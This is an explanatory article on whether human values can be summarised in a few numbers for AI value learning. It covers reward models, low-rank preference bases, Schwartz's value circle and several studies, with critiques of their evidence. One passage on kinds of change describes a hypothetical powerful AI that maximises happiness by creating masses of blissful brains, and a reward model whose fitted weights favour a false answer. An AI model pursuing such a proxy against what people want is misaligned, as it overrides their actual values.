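# Compact representations of human values and their stability under change

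## What is a compact representation of human values, and what would it be for?

A compact representation of human values is a short description of what people care about, often just a few numbers per person, that a machine can use to predict how those people would rank options they haven't yet been shown. Researchers infer it from recorded human judgements, such as a choice between two chatbot answers or a rating of an action. Inferring values this way, instead of writing them down by hand, is called value learning. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want.

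The problem is partly whether a few numbers are enough to describe human values, and partly whether those numbers will still work as the system using them changes. The system may become more capable, come to model the world in different terms, or be replaced by a newer model. Numbers that fitted people's judgements at the start might then favour things those people would reject.

Even critics of the approach see why people would want a short description of human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers the opposite extreme, a full list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the universe. The list would take up an enormous amount of space and give almost no guidance on choices it leaves out. A short description has to generalise to such choices, and it may also need fewer judgements to learn.

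### Values, preferences and rewards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a preference as only an ordering of two options, and values as the concepts that supply reasons for the ordering, such as honesty, beauty and health. Someone who picks a blunt answer over a soothing one may value honesty, or may be in a hurry. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point with addiction, which produces firm preferences that the addict may not endorse.

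Alignment research mostly works with preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. They selected papers that cite four well-known works, most of them on training models from human preferences, so the selection accounts for some of the reliance on preferences. They also judged that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure is less reliable because pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

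A reward function gives each outcome or answer a number for how good it is. A reward model is a neural network that engineers train on judgements to approximate such a function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its last internal state into a single score. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The internal state is an embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text, and a direction in the space of such lists can stand for a property such as politeness. The embeddings used in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) have 4,096 numbers per text.

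The link between rewards and judgements is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It allows for the fact that people do not always choose what they rate higher, least of all when two options are close. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. The model treats human error as noise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is often systematic, as when the wording of a question shifts the answer.

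### A worked example

Four answers to a medical question each have a score on two features, clarity and warmth. Answer A scores (2, 0), B scores (0, 2), C scores (1, 1) and D scores (2, 2). *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) calls a feature like this a preference dimension, meaning an attribute that affects which option someone prefers, like the sweetness of a drink. Three people weight the features differently. Iris cares only about clarity, with weights (1, 0), Omar cares only about warmth, (0, 1), and Lena cares about both equally, (0.5, 0.5). A person's reward for an answer is their clarity weight times its clarity score, plus their warmth weight times its warmth score.

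| | A (2, 0) | B (0, 2) | C (1, 1) | D (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Omar (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lena (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Iris's reward for A exceeds her reward for C by 1, so she prefers A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Omar prefers A with probability 0.27, and Lena with probability 0.5. If all three are instead asked to choose between C and D, each prefers D with probability 0.73, so their answers show nothing about how they differ. A single choice of D also doesn't show which feature decided it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds this weakness in Bradley–Terry training generally. The choice of questions, part of what researchers call elicitation, therefore matters a good deal.

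The rank of a table is the number of independent dimensions needed to reproduce it. For a table R with n people and m answers, it is the smallest k for which

R = W F, where W has n rows and k columns, and F has k rows and m columns.

W holds the people's weights and F the answers' features. Lena's row is half of Iris's plus half of Omar's, and Iris's and Omar's rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. The idea is attractive because the rank would stay at 2 even with a million people and every answer ever written, provided that only clarity and warmth counted and that rewards were weighted sums of them. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) assumes this kind of low-rank structure, based on earlier findings that a few hidden factors often govern how preferences vary.

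Real judgements are noisy, and noise pushes the exact rank of a table up to the maximum. Researchers therefore turn to principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions that hold most of the variation. Write xᵢ for person i's row and x̄ for the average row. The first component is

the vector v of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ ((xᵢ − x̄) · v)².

The second component does the same at right angles to the first, and so on. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that two components explain 72.5% of the variance among ten value directions inside a language model. A two-dimensional picture of those directions therefore leaves out the other 27.5%.

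In the example, the average row is (1, 1, 1, 2). Subtracting it from each row leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) for Iris, (−1, 1, 0, 0) for Omar and zeros for Lena. The table has rank 2, but one component, liking A more and B less, accounts for all the remaining variation because the subtraction removed the dimension that all three people share. Eldagla and colleagues make the same split in their method by writing each person's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation. In the example, the population term is (0.5, 0.5), and the deviation is (0.5, −0.5) for Iris, (−0.5, 0.5) for Omar and zero for Lena.

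Replacing clarity and warmth with their sum and their difference, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the table exactly the same. Eldagla and colleagues prove the general version of this for their method. Judgements can determine the space that the axes span, but not the individual axes, so "dimension 1" has no meaning of its own.

The number of dimensions also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how gaps in reward translate into choice probabilities. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order of the answers right. If every number in the table is squared, each person still ranks the answers as before, but Lena's row becomes (1, 1, 1, 4), which is no longer a mixture of the other two rows, and the rank rises to 3. Only the Bradley–Terry assumption rules out the squared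 table, because the squared rewards imply different probabilities (Iris would now choose A over C 95% of the time).

A real dimension of an agent's values can also go unnoticed because it rarely affects the agent's choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) simulates an agent with ten reward functions in strict priority, each of which matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Predictions of the agent's choices stopped improving once the model included seven reward functions. The last three were still part of the agent's preferences, but the first seven rarely all tied.

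### What people would do with it

The most developed use is personalisation. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a preference basis, meaning a small set of reward functions whose weighted sums approximate the reward functions of many people. "Clarity alone" and "warmth alone" would be such a basis for Iris, Omar and Lena. For a new person, the method keeps the basis fixed and learns only a short list of weights, which should take a few comparisons.

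The evidence that this works on real people has since weakened. Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error in the released code let the method tell rejected answers from chosen ones by stray brackets and quotation marks. In their own version, deleting every personal deviation changed accuracy on new choices by only −0.0007. They tested two datasets with one embedding network, so there may be personal differences that this set-up cannot detect.

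Other proposals use a small representation to combine many people's values or to supervise an AI system. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) pairs a low-dimensional basis with a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's rankings into one winner. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models condense people's stated reasons into a few dimensions, each with a name, a summary, and a low and a high pole, so that a person can read what the system has inferred and correct it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) groups twelve candidate values into four for steering a language model's answers to climate questions. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system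 represents the disagreements of a population.

### Three meanings of "compact"

People debating whether human values are compact conflate three claims: that people's values differ along only a few dimensions, that one person's reward function has few features, and that values have a short description length. Description length is the amount of information needed to specify something to a reader with stated background knowledge.

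If everyone on Earth had the same reward function with a thousand features, people's values would not differ along any dimension, but each person's values would still have a thousand features. If instead a thousand people each cared about a single, different feature, every reward function would have only one feature, but the table of rewards would have rank 1,000. This second population also has a very short description, at least for a reader who already has a numbered list of the features: person n cares only about feature n.

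Values with few dimensions and few features can still require a very long description. If everyone cared only about helpfulness, there would be one feature and no disagreement, but a programmer would need a long description to explain helpfulness to a machine without the concept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that judging whether an act is helpful means estimating the goals of the person helped and then working out whether the act served those goals. A language model that has already learned the concept from human text needs only a short pointer to it, perhaps one direction in its embedding space.

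The best-known argument against compact values concerns description length. The Alignment Forum's page on *complexity of value* holds that no short program could make an AI do acceptably right things without looking further at humans. Its main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and good reputation, which are hard to reduce to one another. The page adds that most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly. That applies to strings picked at random, which human values are not, so the argument depends mainly on the list. Finding a table of judgements with rank 5 would not refute the thesis.

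Counting features by name is also unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues measured the effective rank of the directions for eleven named concepts, including helpfulness and safety. Effective rank counts directions but gives less weight to those that nearly repeat others, and here it was 3.48. The directions for "safety" and "values" were nearly identical.

### Three kinds of change

A representation is invariant under a change if it ranks the same things in the same order afterwards. Three changes could alter the ranking, each in a different way.

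A more capable system can find a wider range of options. Suppose a third feature, truth, also matters to Lena, but answers A to D were all equally true, so her judgements don't show that she values it. A stronger system then finds answer E, which has clarity 6 and warmth 6 but makes a false central claim. Lena's fitted reward for E is 6, against 2 for D, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts with 98% confidence that she will prefer the false answer. *Complexity of value* gives a larger example. An AI that wants only human happiness, and can influence the world only slightly, may well give people more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. It would then behave much like an AI that cared about freedom. A very powerful AI with the same goal could produce more happiness by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes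 a general tendency for both people and machines to maximise a proxy once it becomes the objective. Developers commonly respond by penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point during training. This keeps its answers closer to familiar ones but doesn't change the reward function.

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to model the world. When that set changes, in what is called an ontology shift, the terms someone used to state a value may no longer refer to anything, or may refer to two things at once. Alignment theorists call severe cases ontological crises. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of a system trained to value transparency, in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce fluent explanations that do not match how they reached an answer, the concept splits into clear explanation and faithful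 explanation. Iris's weight of 1 on clarity becomes ambiguous in the same way. If every clear answer she judged was also faithful, then weights of 1 on clarity and 0 on faithfulness fit her record perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or a half each, so her past judgements cannot show which she meant.

A successor system is a model that replaces an earlier one. It may be a retrained or scaled-up version of the earlier model, or a new model that the earlier one built. The representation may fail in a successor even if the options and concepts stay the same, because weights have meaning only together with the embedding they belong to. If a successor stores warmth first and clarity second, Iris's weights (1, 0), copied over unchanged, now rank B above A. Real embeddings have thousands of unlabelled coordinates, so nobody would spot such a swap by looking at them.

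Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts, then used each model's texts to find a direction for each concept in a single embedding space. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The two models' directions were nearly the same for creativity (0.95) but somewhat opposed for repetition (−0.25), and the average over all six concepts was 0.67. Directions from two halves of one model's texts agreed at 0.85 or better, so noise does not explain the gap between models. The embedding network stayed the same throughout, whereas a real successor would usually have a new one.

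## How many dimensions do psychologists find in people's stated values?

Psychologists were describing values with a few numbers long before reward models existed. They mostly use questionnaires that ask people what matters to them in general, instead of having them choose between particular options. Published counts include two, four, six, ten and nineteen dimensions or types of value, and all of these except six can describe the same data.

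### From questions to dimensions

Most of the results below are based on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed. Each question, or item, describes another person in a sentence, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her". Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). According to *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), this indirect form suits people who have never put their own values into words.

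Some people rate every value highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average from their answers, which leaves only relative priorities. They then compute correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show which answers rise and fall together across respondents.

Factor analysis explains the correlations by supposing that a few hidden quantities, called factors, drive the answers. For one item and one factor, the model is

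x = τ + λη + ε.

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is the person's level of the hidden value. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises for each unit of η, the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is noise. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check how well the model reproduces the data. A good fit with nineteen factors shows that nineteen is a workable number, but a model with eighteen might also have fit well.

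Multidimensional scaling draws a map instead. It turns each correlation into a distance dᵢⱼ, longer for lower correlations, and looks for positions pᵢ on a plane that minimise

Σ (|pᵢ − pⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs.

Many analyses use a looser version that preserves only the order of the distances.

If values lie on a circle and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them, two numbers per value are enough to reproduce every correlation. For example, with independence at 0°, novelty at 45° and obedience at 180°, independence correlates at 0.71 with novelty and at −1 with obedience, and novelty correlates at −0.71 with obedience. The two numbers are the cosine and sine of each value's angle, because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b. The table of correlations therefore has rank 2, however many values it includes. Real correlations are much weaker, so each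 value also varies in ways that its place on the circle doesn't capture.

### Schwartz's circle

In his 1992 theory, Schwartz defined values as goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life. He derived ten of them from three requirements that every society faces: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate, and the survival of groups. The ten, in order around the circle, are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for people one is close to, and universalism is care for all people and for nature.

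Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (achievement and power) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

The order predicts which values will conflict. An action that serves one value can also serve its neighbours, but it will usually work against the values opposite it. Defying an authority, for example, expresses self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts such as power against universalism, or tradition against hedonism, as near-universal. The questionnaires test this only indirectly. They show that people who rate power highly tend to give universalism a lower priority, whereas the theory concerns what happens when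 one person wants both.

Schwartz always regarded the number of values, ten, as a convenience. He compared the circle of values to the colour wheel, which people can divide into as many named colours as they need. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the circle into nineteen values, for instance by splitting security into personal safety and the stability of society. They tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students. The first model fitted too poorly by one of their main measures, so they dropped nine of the 57 items. With the remaining 48, nineteen factors fitted acceptably in the larger part of the data and slightly less well in the rest, where many answers were missing. No two factors correlated above 0.80, and the average correlation was below 0.2.

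The same 48 items also formed a recognisable circle on a two-dimensional map. The researchers could tell nineteen priorities apart. Two coordinates are needed to show which priorities lie near each other, but two scores per person would not reproduce that person's nineteen priorities.

The theory placed universalism next to self-direction and benevolence next to the conservation values, but in 2012 the data showed universalism and benevolence in each other's places. Schwartz and his collaborators later changed the theory to match, so when Schwartz and Cieciuch reported that data from 49 cultural groups reproduced the theorised order perfectly, they were testing the corrected order. The original theory did not fully predict this result, but the result is still good evidence because it comes from 53,472 new respondents using 32 language versions.

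The pooled map also hides some variation between groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled one using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. They counted coefficients above 0.90 as congruent and those below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. All 49 groups were congruent on the first dimension and 40 were on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85.

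### Lists that did not reduce

Answers to a values survey do not always reduce to a few dimensions. Milton Rokeach's survey, published in 1973, asks respondents to rank 18 "terminal" values, which are desirable states such as freedom or a world at peace, and then 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as honesty or courage. Norman Feather and E. R. Peay tried to reduce the 36 values to underlying factors in 1975, and Charles Johnston tried again in 1995, but neither attempt produced a set of factors that held up consistently.

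The format may be part of the reason. Each value is a single phrase, so researchers can't separate a lasting priority from a passing reaction to the wording. Ranking also means that one value can move up only if another moves down. In 1993, Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker questioned whether two people who rank "freedom" have the same thing in mind, and how Rokeach had chosen his 36 values from several hundred candidates.

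Schwartz built his first questionnaire on Rokeach's work but used several items per value and looked for a circular order instead of separate clusters. This probably helped, since values that overlap with their neighbours are hard to sort into separate factors. Other researchers still divide values differently. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares Schwartz's nineteen values with a "functional theory" that groups 18 values into six types. The number of types therefore depends largely on how finely researchers choose to divide values.

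### Nations and persons

The best-known two-dimensional picture of values describes countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based it on the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation in decisions. The two dimensions explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance in ten indicators.

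That percentage refers to differences between national averages, and it may be a poor guide to individuals. An invented example shows why. Two people in each country rate religion and national pride out of ten.

| Country | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 7) | (7, 1) | (4, 4) |
| B | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
| C | (3, 9) | (9, 3) | (6, 6) |

The country averages lie on a straight line, so one dimension, "traditional values", explains all the variance between countries. The same dimension explains only 7% of the variance among the six people. Most of the variation among them is within countries, where the more religious person is the less patriotic one, and averaging cancels out these differences.

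Real surveys may be less extreme than this, but a result about countries can't establish how many numbers are needed to describe a person's values. Schwartz models cultures and individuals separately. For cultures, *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) uses three dimensions, each with two opposing ends, instead of the two axes for individuals.

Researchers disagree even about how many dimensions describe the differences between countries. Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Welzel calculated that the data only weakly justify two dimensions, and that one might be enough. Agner Fog argued in 2020 that many studies of culture find similar factors but look different because they rotate the axes differently. The axes of a preference basis can also be rotated, so its "dimension 1" has no meaning of its own.

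### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three grades of invariance, each stricter than the last. The grades correspond to the parts of the equation x = τ + λη + ε.

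Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. It fails if "staying healthy" belongs to the security factor in one country and the pleasure factor in another. Something like this happened with an earlier Schwartz questionnaire, where the health item lay far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings λ. Suppose a one-unit rise in the value "power" raises agreement with "being wealthy is important" by 1 point in one country but by only 0.2 in another, where nearly everybody needs money. The item measures power in both countries, but the same difference in power between two people produces a five times larger difference in agreement in the first. With metric invariance, researchers can compare across countries how values relate to other things, such as political opinions.

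Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts τ to be equal across countries. If a translation makes "respecting tradition" sound milder, everyone in that country may answer a point higher than equally traditional people elsewhere. Comparisons within the country still work, but the country's average is a point too high. Without scalar invariance, researchers can't safely say that one country values tradition more than another.

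The Schwartz questionnaires usually pass the first two tests and have trouble with the third:

| Questionnaire and sample | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 items, European Social Survey | Seven values, after merging neighbours | Yes, for the seven | No |
| 57-item version (48 analysed), eight countries | Yes | Yes | 10 of 19 values |
| Revised 57 items, 49 cultural groups | Three of four sets of values | Three of four sets | None |

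Self-enhancement, the set that contains achievement and the two kinds of power, was the exception. Its three values were clearly distinct in only 22 of the 49 groups. The model fitted worse in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people draw fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest when resources are scarce. After they allowed two pairs of similarly worded items to share extra variation, the set passed the configural test and nearly passed the metric one. Scalar invariance failed by a wide margin. Even for self-transcendence, the set with the best results, requiring equal intercepts lowered a fit index by 0.07, when the usual limit is 0.01.

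Cieciuch and colleagues got a more favourable result for the eight countries by relaxing the test. They allowed loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries as long as the differences averaged zero, and all nineteen values then passed at the scalar level. They reused the same survey responses, so the improvement came from the looser test, not from a changed questionnaire. It is still unclear how much difference is harmless.

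Moral foundations theory has similar problems. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed the theory, which traces moral judgement to a handful of concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its best-known finding is that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, whereas conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Researchers disagree about the number of concerns. Some merge the five into two groups, with care and fairness in one and the rest in the other, while a later questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* advises against comparing average scores across cultures because the main questionnaire lacks support for scalar invariance, though it found satisfactory results within several countries, including Japan and Russia.

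### The circle from text alone

A language model can recover much of Schwartz's circle without any human answers. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, fed the 57 items of the revised questionnaire to several embedding models. The raw embeddings all looked alike, because the sentences share so much of their wording, and opposed values did not come out as opposed. The method they call SQuID removes what the items have in common by subtracting the average embedding:

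yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ = (1/57) Σ yᵢ.

They then combined the items into nineteen values and correlated every pair, which gives 171 correlations. These agreed with the human correlations at r = 0.74, which squares to the headline figure of 55% of the variance explained. This figure describes variance in how similar the values are to each other and doesn't measure how much of the differences between people the model could explain. The subtraction guarantees some negative correlations but doesn't determine which pairs are negative, so the agreement with human data is informative.

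The title also claims results "on par with human data", which is true of one measure. The items for each value were slightly more consistent with each other in the best model's embeddings (0.77 on average) than in human answers (0.70). But consistency in embeddings shows that the items have similar meanings, while in human data it shows that people answer them alike. The model did less well on the map itself. Its congruence with the pooled human map was 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second, and Schwartz and Cieciuch would count the second figure as a clear mismatch.

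The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have seen the items and the theory in training. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because their prompts did not mention the aim of recovering the circle. The published version (Pellert and colleagues, 2026) adds three personality questionnaires, and SQuID consistently widened the range of correlations on them. This suggests the subtraction is useful on other questionnaires too, though a wider range is not necessarily more accurate.

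If memorisation is not the explanation, ordinary language already contains much of the information about which values go together. That is useful for a machine that needs a short way to refer to a human concept. It also raises a doubt about the human results, because part of the circle may reflect how people understand the sentences rather than what motivates them. Text alone isn't enough to separate the two, or to place a particular person on the circle, which requires that person's judgements.

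### From priorities to choices

The questionnaires reproducibly find a similar arrangement of abstract priorities, and an adult's priorities keep a fairly stable order over time. It is less certain whether these priorities predict particular choices. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. The value people placed on a stable society strongly predicted whether they thought immigration had bad consequences, but the value they placed on personal safety did not predict it at all. These two kinds of security are close together on the circle, so summarizing values on two axes would have lost most of the distinction between them. The study also measured opinions in a survey, which are closer to answers on a values questionnaire than decisions are.

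Measurement error limits prediction further. Schwartz and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.66 between people's scores for independent thought and their true level of that value. Even if the value completely determined a choice, the scores would correlate with the choice at no more than about 0.66. People also differ too little on some values for the scores to tell them apart. On the six-point scale, care for those close to oneself averaged 5.41 (standard deviation 0.60), while the value placed on wealth averaged 3.05 (standard deviation 1.22).

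Schwartz's account of how values affect behaviour gives another reason to expect value scores to predict behaviour only weakly. People trade off all the values relevant to a situation, so a high score on one value matters only if the options differ on it. They must also judge which option serves that value. Iris and Omar could both give benevolence the top rating and still disagree about whether a clear answer or a warm one is kinder to a sick person.

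## How many dimensions appear in people's choices between AI answers?

Studies of people's choices between chatbot answers have reported 21 dimensions, about 100, or just one. These numbers differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things: the reasons a language model gives for people's choices, the ways answers differ, and the ways people differ. Only the last count would show that people's values vary along a few dimensions, and it has the least evidence behind it.

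### Reasons written by a language model

The figure of 21 comes from Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single question, and did not end in a tie. They showed each pair of answers to the language model GPT-4o, told it which answer the visitor had preferred, and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o then merged the resulting 4,469 differently worded reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the conversations.

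The most common categories were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%), relevance (15%) and engagement (11%). Most conversations had two.

According to the abstract, the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The analysis never groups choices by person, so it can't measure variation across individuals. Elsewhere the paper describes the same figure as a share of the 4,469 distinct reasons, but its tables show only 2,752 of those, or 62%, in the 21 categories. The figure is most plausibly the share of all labels GPT-4o assigned, counting repeats, that fall into the 21 categories.

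Categories can cover every label without explaining people's choices. If GPT-4o had given "clarity" as the reason for every vote, that one category would cover 100% of the labels, but we would learn nothing about how people differ. The labels also couldn't predict a new vote, because GPT-4o names a reason only after seeing which answer won. The number of categories also depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 3% would have left 11.

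The 21 categories are also not independent. Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o phrase every reason as a preference for more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness became separate categories, although they are nearly opposite ends of one scale.

Most of the categories concern style, such as organization, humor and tone, partly because the prompt asked for "stylistic reason(s)". Accuracy, relevance and following instructions are exceptions, but nothing on the list resembles honesty, fairness or freedom. The 21 categories could also have been different with a different mix of questions. Engineering and technology was the largest topic, at 27%, and the reasons varied by topic. Humor, for example, was almost absent from computer science and more common in arts and humanities.

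To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues paid 50 people to look at 20 pairs of answers each. These raters saw which answer had won and ticked possible explanations from a list containing GPT-4o's reason, four reasons drawn from wider pools, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the raters could tick several boxes and were explaining other people's votes, so the result shows only that the reasons are plausible.

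Some categories work as training targets. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model on conversations labelled "concise", its answers became about 60% shorter. They tested 21 categories on each of two models, and a language-model judge found a significant improvement in 14 of the 42 combinations and a significant decline in three. One of the declines was in clarity, the most common category.

### The ways in which answers differ

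Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for dimensions without asking a language model for reasons. For each comparison they take the embeddings of the two answers and subtract:

z = e(chosen answer) − e(rejected answer).

They did this for 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and ran a principal component analysis on the differences. Each component w defines a reward function, w · e(answer), which they call a head. A component's sign is arbitrary, so in their main experiments they used 50 components and their negatives, making 100 heads.

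They then compared the best of the top 100 heads with a single head trained in the usual way, using embeddings from two reward models. They made the comparison on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and RPR, which contains choices made for a stated purpose, such as humor. The numbers are shares of choices predicted correctly.

| Test set | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best of 100 | Llama3-8B, trained head | Llama3-8B, best of 100 |
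|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| RPR, overall | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| RPR, user-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| RPR, storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| RPR, scientific rigor | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
| RPR, humor | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.952 |

The scores in the "best of 100" columns are too high, because Luo and colleagues chose the best head for each row using the same data they report. Each RPR category has only a little over 80 comparisons. On a test that small, a useless head would score 0.5 on average, give or take 0.05, and the best of 100 unrelated useless heads would reach about 0.64 by chance. Scores of 0.8 or more are well above that, so some heads do track something real, but a lead like 0.964 over 0.940 is a difference of only about two comparisons.

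A second experiment used five comparisons from each RPR category to weight the 100 heads instead of picking a single one. With Gemma-2B, this raised overall accuracy from 0.714 to 0.900. Weighting 100 randomly generated heads in the same way reached 0.848, so roughly 70% of the gain came from having many different heads and a few examples to weight them with. With Llama3-8B, the better of two random sets accounted for about a third of the gain.

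The components beat random heads by the most when the embeddings came from a language model with no reward-model training (0.796 against 0.630). That is a 26% gain over the random heads and about a 7% gain over the trained head, which scored 0.746. The paper mistakenly reports the 26% as the gain over the trained head.

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect principal components to match preferences, and it contains a sign error. They start from the usual Bradley–Terry training objective, with a penalty λ on large w, and assume that the differences z average zero. At the optimum, the gradient must vanish:

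E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw = 0.

For small t they replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct, where c is an unspecified constant. With Σ for the covariance matrix of z, this gives Σw = (2λ/c)w, which is the equation for a principal component. But 1 − σ(t) falls as t rises, and its slope at zero is −¼. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so with c = −¼ the only solution is w = 0. If w must have length 1, as the paper also assumes, the objective without the penalty becomes

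E[log σ(w · z)] ≈ −log 2 − ⅛ wᵀΣw,

and the best w is the direction of least variance. That is the last principal component, not the first.

They subtract the average of z to make it zero, which removes most of what a reward model needs to learn, because that average is what chosen answers have more of than rejected ones. Suppose that in two comparisons people chose the clearer answer, by one point of clarity each time. The chosen answer was ten words longer in the first comparison and ten words shorter in the second. With length listed first, the differences are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and subtracting the average leaves (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Clarity predicts both choices but has no variance left, so the first principal component is length, which predicts only one of them.

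Luo and colleagues call the link to principal components approximate, and their first component predicted about as well as the trained head. This may be because most of their embeddings came from networks already trained as reward models, and that training may have made the differences that matter for reward the largest ones.

These components can't count the dimensions of people's values for a more basic reason. If everyone had made the opposite choice, every z would become −z, but the covariance matrix would stay the same because it is built from products in which both factors would change sign. People's choices affect the matrix only through the subtracted average, so the components describe almost entirely how pairs of answers differ, whoever is choosing. The analysis doesn't follow individual people, and although accuracy stopped improving at about 100 heads, that number depends on the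 answers, the embedding network and the test categories.

### Shared bases and personal weights

To find out how people differ, researchers need to know who made each choice. *LoRe* and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use that information in nearly the same way. Both write person u's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as a weighted sum of K shared basis functions:

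rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵤₖRₖ(x, y).

This is the factorisation R = W F from the first section, with functions that can score any answer in place of a fixed list of answers. In the experiments of *LoRe*, each basis function is a direction in a fixed embedding space of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers fit the basis functions and everyone's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With the basis functions fixed, they then choose a new person's weights to minimise

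Σ log(1 + exp(−w · (R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)))),

summed over that person's few comparisons. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

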